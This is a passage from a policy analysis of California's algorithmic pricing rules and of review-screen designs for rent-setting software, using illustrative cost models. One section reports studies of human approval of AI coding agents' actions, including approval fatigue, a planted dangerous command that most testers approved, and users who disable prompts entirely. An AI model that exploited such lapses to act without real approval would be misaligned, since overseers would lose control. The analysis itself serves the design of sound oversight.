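Other governments have restricted only the software itself. New York recently limited landlords' use of algorithmic pricing software, Brumfield reports. While the New York bill, S.7882, was still pending, Paul, Weiss noted that it applied only to housing and was much narrower than California's law. San Francisco's law also covers housing and focuses on software that uses private data. Berkeley restricted rent-setting algorithms, and RealPage challenged the restriction in court. A separate California bill, SB 52, which was pending in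 mid-2025, would have banned supplying a rental pricing algorithm to two or more landlords in the same market for setting their rents.

A ban on private data and a ban on coercion can give opposite answers about the same product:

| Software for landlords | Ban on private competitor data | California's coercion ban |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, refusal takes one click | Covered | Not covered |
| Public data, refusal forfeits a large discount | Not covered | Probably covered |
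| Private data, refusal forfeits a large discount | Covered | Probably covered |
| Public data, refusal takes one click | Not covered | Not covered |

In the first row, California could still rely on its conspiracy ban, but it would have to prove an agreement. A ban on the data requires no such proof, and a landlord could not defend itself by showing that it was free to refuse the recommended price. Neither a coercion ban nor the refusal rule in the RealPage judgment addresses anchoring.

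Bans on using shared data are also easier to enforce than bans on coercion. Source code settled the question of shared data in Mach v. Yardi, but it could not settle a coercion claim. If renters brought a coercion claim about conduct since January 2026, the case would center on the revenue managers' weekly calls, the single approver and the exceptions report, and the renters would no longer have to prove that the landlords had agreed with one another.

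### Enforcement so far

The first prominent lawsuit to use the new law does not rely on the coercion ban. On June 22, 2026, three California drivers sued Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, and gas station companies including Marathon, 7-Eleven, Circle K and Walmart. Their complaint, *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, by Economides and other lawyers, alleges that the companies gave Kalibrate private data and let it make up to 90% of their pricing decisions. The complaint's antitrust count cites only the conspiracy ban, while a second count, under California's unfair competition law, refers to the new section as a whole. ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one of the first to cite the amendments.

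The choice makes sense for drivers who want to hold the stations responsible, because any stations that Kalibrate had coerced would be its victims. But the complaint alleges that Marathon and BP controlled whether their franchisees adopted the software. A franchisee that had to charge Kalibrate's prices or lose its franchise would have a more natural coercion claim, against the franchisor. If the franchisor required it only to install the software, the claim would face the same difficulty as one based on an exclusive-use contract.

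The case may test another part of AB 325 first. The law lets a Cartwright Act complaint go forward if it plausibly alleges a conspiracy, even if it alleges no facts that tend to rule out independent action. The drivers sued in federal court, and Morgan Lewis doubts that federal judges will apply this rule, since they normally use their own standards for complaints. The rule would matter less to a coercion claim, which doesn't require a conspiracy.

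As far as is publicly known, the Attorney General has not announced a case under the coercion ban. In January 2026 his office wrote to retail, grocery and hotel businesses, mainly about using customers' personal data to set individual prices. It also asked what the businesses were doing to comply with laws on algorithmic pricing and competition, according to the California Department of Justice's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing*.

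California's attorney general has separately accused Amazon of coercive price fixing that affected Walmart, Target and other retailers through brands such as Levi Strauss. A judge refused to block the alleged conduct before trial because the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing, according to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*. The ruling does not appear to interpret AB 325, so vendors still have no judicial definition of "coerces" to design around.

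## Review designs compared on one example

Neither California's coercion ban nor the RealPage judgment specifies what a review screen should look like, so a vendor still has to choose a design. This section compares the options using a small model with illustrative numbers, not data from a real building.

### How large an error a manager lets through

Suppose charging a rent *d* dollars away from the manager's own estimate costs 0.01 × *d*² dollars a morning. A $10 gap then costs $1, a $40 gap $16 and an $80 gap $64. Small gaps cost little because a slightly higher rent nearly makes up for a slightly longer wait for a tenant. Garcia and colleagues used a loss of the same shape for hotel rooms, and note that it follows from a common assumption about how demand falls as the price rises.

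Refusing a recommendation costs the manager *c*, which covers her time and whatever she would pay to avoid arguing about it. If she cares about the owner's losses as much as he does, she accepts any gap up to

√(*c* / 0.01)

She accepts gaps of up to $30 if refusing costs her $9, and up to $60 if it costs her $36. At $36 an hour, five minutes of typing costs $3, so most of either cost would have to come from the unpleasantness of defending the refusal.

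Suppose the software recommends a price $40 too high for one floor plan every morning, which costs the owner $16 each day the manager accepts it. If refusing costs the manager $9, she refuses every time. If refusing costs her $36, she accepts every time, and after 20 mornings the owner has lost $320. Her knowledge and the software's forecasts are the same in both cases.

The log would not show the problem. When a written reason is required, the manager still refuses a recommendation that is $70 too high, so the few refusals all look sensible. The $40 errors would appear only as acceptances, so an owner reading the log might conclude that the written reasons were filtering out bad overrides.

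A weak incentive has the same effect as a high refusal cost. If the manager feels only a quarter of the owner's loss and a refusal costs her $9, she accepts gaps of up to $60. She would also refuse more often if each refusal lasted longer. If one $36 refusal held for 20 mornings, it would prevent 20 days of losses, and she would refuse any gap above about $13. Under RealPage's alleged procedure, she had to refuse again each morning, so the same effort prevented only one day's loss.

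### Twenty floor plans and six designs

Suppose the manager has 20 floor plans that each rent for about $2,000. One morning, 14 of the recommendations are right and six are too high: three by $20, two by $40 and one by $80. Accepting all of them would cost the owner $108.

Assume that the manager's own price would be right, which is generous, and that seeing the software's price first pulls her a fifth of the way towards it. She needs two minutes to check a recommendation, three to work out her own price from scratch and five to write a reason. The six designs are:

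- Auto-accept with the vendor's limits. Rents change automatically by up to 3% a day, and she checks the rest. Only the recommendation that is $80 too high exceeds the limit.
- Reasons for refusals only. One click accepts everything, and each refusal costs her $36 in typing and awkwardness.
- Equal effort. Accepting and refusing each take one quick action per floor plan, with no reason required.
- Own price first. She enters a rent for each floor plan before she sees the recommendation.
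- Sampled reasons. Accepting and refusing take equal effort, but after she has finished, the software picks two of the 20 decisions at random and asks her to explain them.
- Her own limits. Once a month she sets a floor and a ceiling for each floor plan, with the ceiling $30 above the rent she thinks is right. She checks only recommendations outside them.

| Design | Minutes that morning | Errors caught, of 6 | Cost of the errors left | With her time added |
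|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept with the vendor's limits | 2 | 1 | $47 | $48 |
| Reasons for refusals only | 45 | 1 | $47 | $74 |
| Equal effort | 40 | 6 | $4 | $28 |
| Own price first | 60 | 6 | $0 | $36 |
| Sampled reasons | 50 | 6 | $4 | $34 |
| Her own limits | 8 | 3 | $16 | $21 |

Requiring reasons only for refusals stops no more errors than auto-accept and takes 43 minutes longer. The manager notices all six errors but thinks only the largest is worth refusing, so the time she spends on the other five is wasted. She can also skip the review and accept everything with one click, which saves her 45 minutes and costs the owner another $61.

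Auto-accept catches the $80 error only because it came with a large increase. If the software had reached the same rent in two steps of 2.5%, neither step would have needed her approval. The landlord can also remove the check by widening the limits or by turning on partial acceptance.

When accepting and overriding take equal effort, the manager has no reason to accept a price she thinks is wrong. The remaining $4 comes from anchoring, because each rent she enters is still a fifth of the way from her own estimate to the software's. But the design gives her no reason to think about the price, and she can finish the review by pressing "accept" 20 times.

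Asking for her own price first removes the anchoring loss but takes another 20 minutes, which cost $12. The extra time isn't worth it when the pull is a fifth. It would be worth it if the pull were a half, roughly what Northcraft and Neale found for estate agents, because the loss would then be $27. The design breaks even when the pull is a third. She could evade it by typing yesterday's rent as her estimate, and the log would then record an independent judgment that she never made. A landlord could reduce the cost and the temptation by asking for her own price on only four floor plans a day, chosen at random. This would take four extra minutes and produce the figure that ordinary logs lack. Experiments on deciding before seeing advice give little reason to expect more than that.

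Sampled reasons look worse than equal effort in the table because the table assumes that the manager always checks. They help by making it risky for her to skip the check. If she accepts a recommendation that is $40 too high every morning, there is a 65% chance that she will have to explain it at least once within ten mornings. A rule that covers only refusals would never require her to explain it.

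The software has to choose the sample after she has decided, since otherwise she could check only those two prices. The rent can take effect before she gives her reasons, so the request does not delay an override. She could evade the request with a stock phrase such as "market conditions", much as hospital staff typed nonsense into override boxes, so someone working for the landlord would have to read the reasons, which is feasible for two a day. The antibiotic trial does not directly show how well this would work, because it required reasons only for the choice the researchers wanted to discourage.

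The manager's own limits have the lowest total cost, although they miss three of the six errors. The missed errors are the $20 ones, which together cost $12. Checking the 17 recommendations inside her limits would catch them, but it would take her 34 minutes and cost about $20. She can defeat this design by setting very wide limits, copying one floor plan's numbers to the rest, or entering whatever the vendor's advisor suggests.

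### Approval of AI agents' actions

The ranking assumes that managers actually consider the prices they are shown. Some of the best evidence on this comes from software development, where AI agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, long asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. Approving a command took about as much effort as denying it, and neither required a reason, so the arrangement resembled the equal-effort design.

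Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. Either rate could be reasonable, because most commands are harmless.

The company's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

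If the property manager caught pricing errors at the testers' average rate, the equal-effort design would leave about $94 of errors uncaught each morning, twice as much as auto-accept with the vendor's limits. She would also reach her fiftieth prompt on the third day, although a night's rest may help, an effect the experiment could not measure.

The manager may well do better than the testers. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed their own projects, and each saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. She faces six errors in 20 recommendations, which should keep her more alert. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its automated checker, and its post is the only account of the study.

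Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, also says that users stop inspecting approvals carefully as they accumulate, especially when engineers run several agents at once. Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to supervising the whole task.

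In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently did not make them more careful, although heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. By analogy, an owner who sees a manager study the monthly accounts carefully can't assume that the manager reads the daily recommendations as closely.

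Some prompts also give the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

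*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a manager has accepted every recommendation for six months, a pricing vendor's advisor might conclude that she is ready for wider auto-accept limits, when she may have stopped reading the recommendations in the second week.

### Approving limits instead of prices

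Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers many actions and arrives when the user still has the whole task in mind. Part of the difference may come from normal revision of plans, so a rejection does not always mean the user found a mistake.

Approving price limits is similar to approving a plan. A manager who reviews prices for 20 floor plans on 250 days a year would make 5,000 decisions and spend about 167 hours on them. If she approved limits each month and checked only the prices outside them, she would spend about 33 hours. With fewer decisions, she would have a better chance of thinking about each one.

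But people may not use limits in this way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action individually. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things, and those rules applied for the rest of the day. For a third group, a model screened the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant.

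People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while those who had set rules blocked about 40%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. When the assistant asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action and 46% for those with the screening model. Every group reported feeling in control.

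Setting the rules may have made people feel protected enough to relax, but the experiment can't show that. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group that set rules. The rules saved little time. The group that set them saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but its total time, including setting the rules, was 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance.

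A rule that always asks is equivalent to auto-accept with 0% limits. Limits save effort only when they decide a price without asking the manager. The study also suggests that reviewers may miss errors in the prices that limits hold back. If the property manager approved two thirds of the wrong prices outside her limits, as Yan's rule-setters did with unrequested actions, the limits would leave about $77 of errors instead of $16.

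The hotel data support the same conclusion. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies already let the software make changes within a set range and require a person's approval outside it. The hotel managers in their study were most likely to copy a recommendation unchanged when it had moved furthest, so requiring approval may not make people concentrate on the decisions that matter most. A vendor could counter this by leaving out the "accept" button for prices outside the range, so that the manager had to type a rent. With three such prices a morning, the extra typing would be trivial.

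Users can also make limits so wide that no price falls outside them. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. It counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect. The automated checker ignores such rules. Pricing software could instead test a landlord's proposed limits on past data. If the limits would have held back none of the last 1,000 recommendations, the landlord would know that they amounted to full automation.

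### Why limits need a floor, a ceiling, a cap on total change and an expiry date

On the evening of December 12, 2014, a pricing tool called RepricerExpress cut independent sellers' prices on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. The sellers used the tool to keep their prices competitive automatically. According to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014), the software had created a self-reinforcing loop that pushed prices down.

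Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the error lasted from 7 to 8 p.m. By the time the owner of one video game retailer spoke to the broadcaster, his company had shipped goods worth £10,990.78. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* quotes another seller who claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours. According to Bold (2014), RepricerExpress needed a few more hours to restore prices where it could, and said that the vast majority of orders had been canceled. But sellers could not cancel orders that had already shipped.

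Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the sellers had set minimum prices, or floors, but the repricing software somehow ignored them. A floor therefore offers little protection if it exists only in the software that might fail. A landlord could also set one in the separate system that publishes rents, so that its website would reject any rent below $1,700 whatever the pricing software sent.

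A ceiling is useful because prices that are too high are harder to notice than prices that are too low. The penny prices attracted buyers immediately, so the sellers found out about the error within hours. A rent that is far too high attracts nobody, which is easy to mistake for a slow month. If an error raised a $2,000 rent to $2,600, the apartment could stand empty for weeks, losing about $67 a day in rent, before anyone suspected the price.

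A loop can move a price a long way in many small steps, even when each change is limited. The news reports do not give the size of the steps on Amazon, but in a hypothetical case, software that cuts the price of a £20 game by 10% every minute would reach a penny after about 72 minutes without exceeding a 10% limit. RealPage's default limits were much tighter, but even they would have allowed a rent to rise by 36% in four weeks. A cap on the total change since a person last approved the price prevents this. With a cap of 30%, the game would fall to £14.58 after three cuts and stay there until the seller approved it.

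A cap on each price would still miss a fault that affects many prices at once. RepricerExpress mispriced thousands of items in the same hour, a pattern that no ordinary change in demand would produce. Claude Code's automated checker returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Pricing software could likewise stop all automatic changes if several floor plans reached their limits on the same morning. The cause might be a real event, such as a storm, but that would also be a good reason for someone to review the prices.

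Limits also go out of date. In the example, the manager's ceilings are $30 above the right rents and catch three of the six errors. If market rents then fall by $20 and she leaves the ceilings alone, they are $50 above the right rents and catch only the $80 error. The cost of the errors they miss rises from $16 to $47. If rents fall by $50, the ceilings catch nothing, and she sees no recommendations to review, just as she would if the software made no errors.

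An expiry date would force the manager to look at each price limit again. In Microsoft's code editor, a developer can approve an agent's command for the current conversation, for the project or for all future sessions, according to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. In the same way, price limits could last a month unless the landlord chose a shorter period. If the limits for all 20 floor plans expired on the same morning, the manager would be tempted to renew them all with one click. It would be better to have one expire each working day, which she could review in two minutes.

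The software also needs a default for limits that nobody renews. If it keeps applying the old limits, the expiry date has no effect. If it stops changing the rent, an absent manager could leave a $2,000 price in place through a month of rising or falling demand, as a hotel's permanent override can. Stopping seems safer for a landlord, as long as the software notifies someone other than the manager who missed the date.
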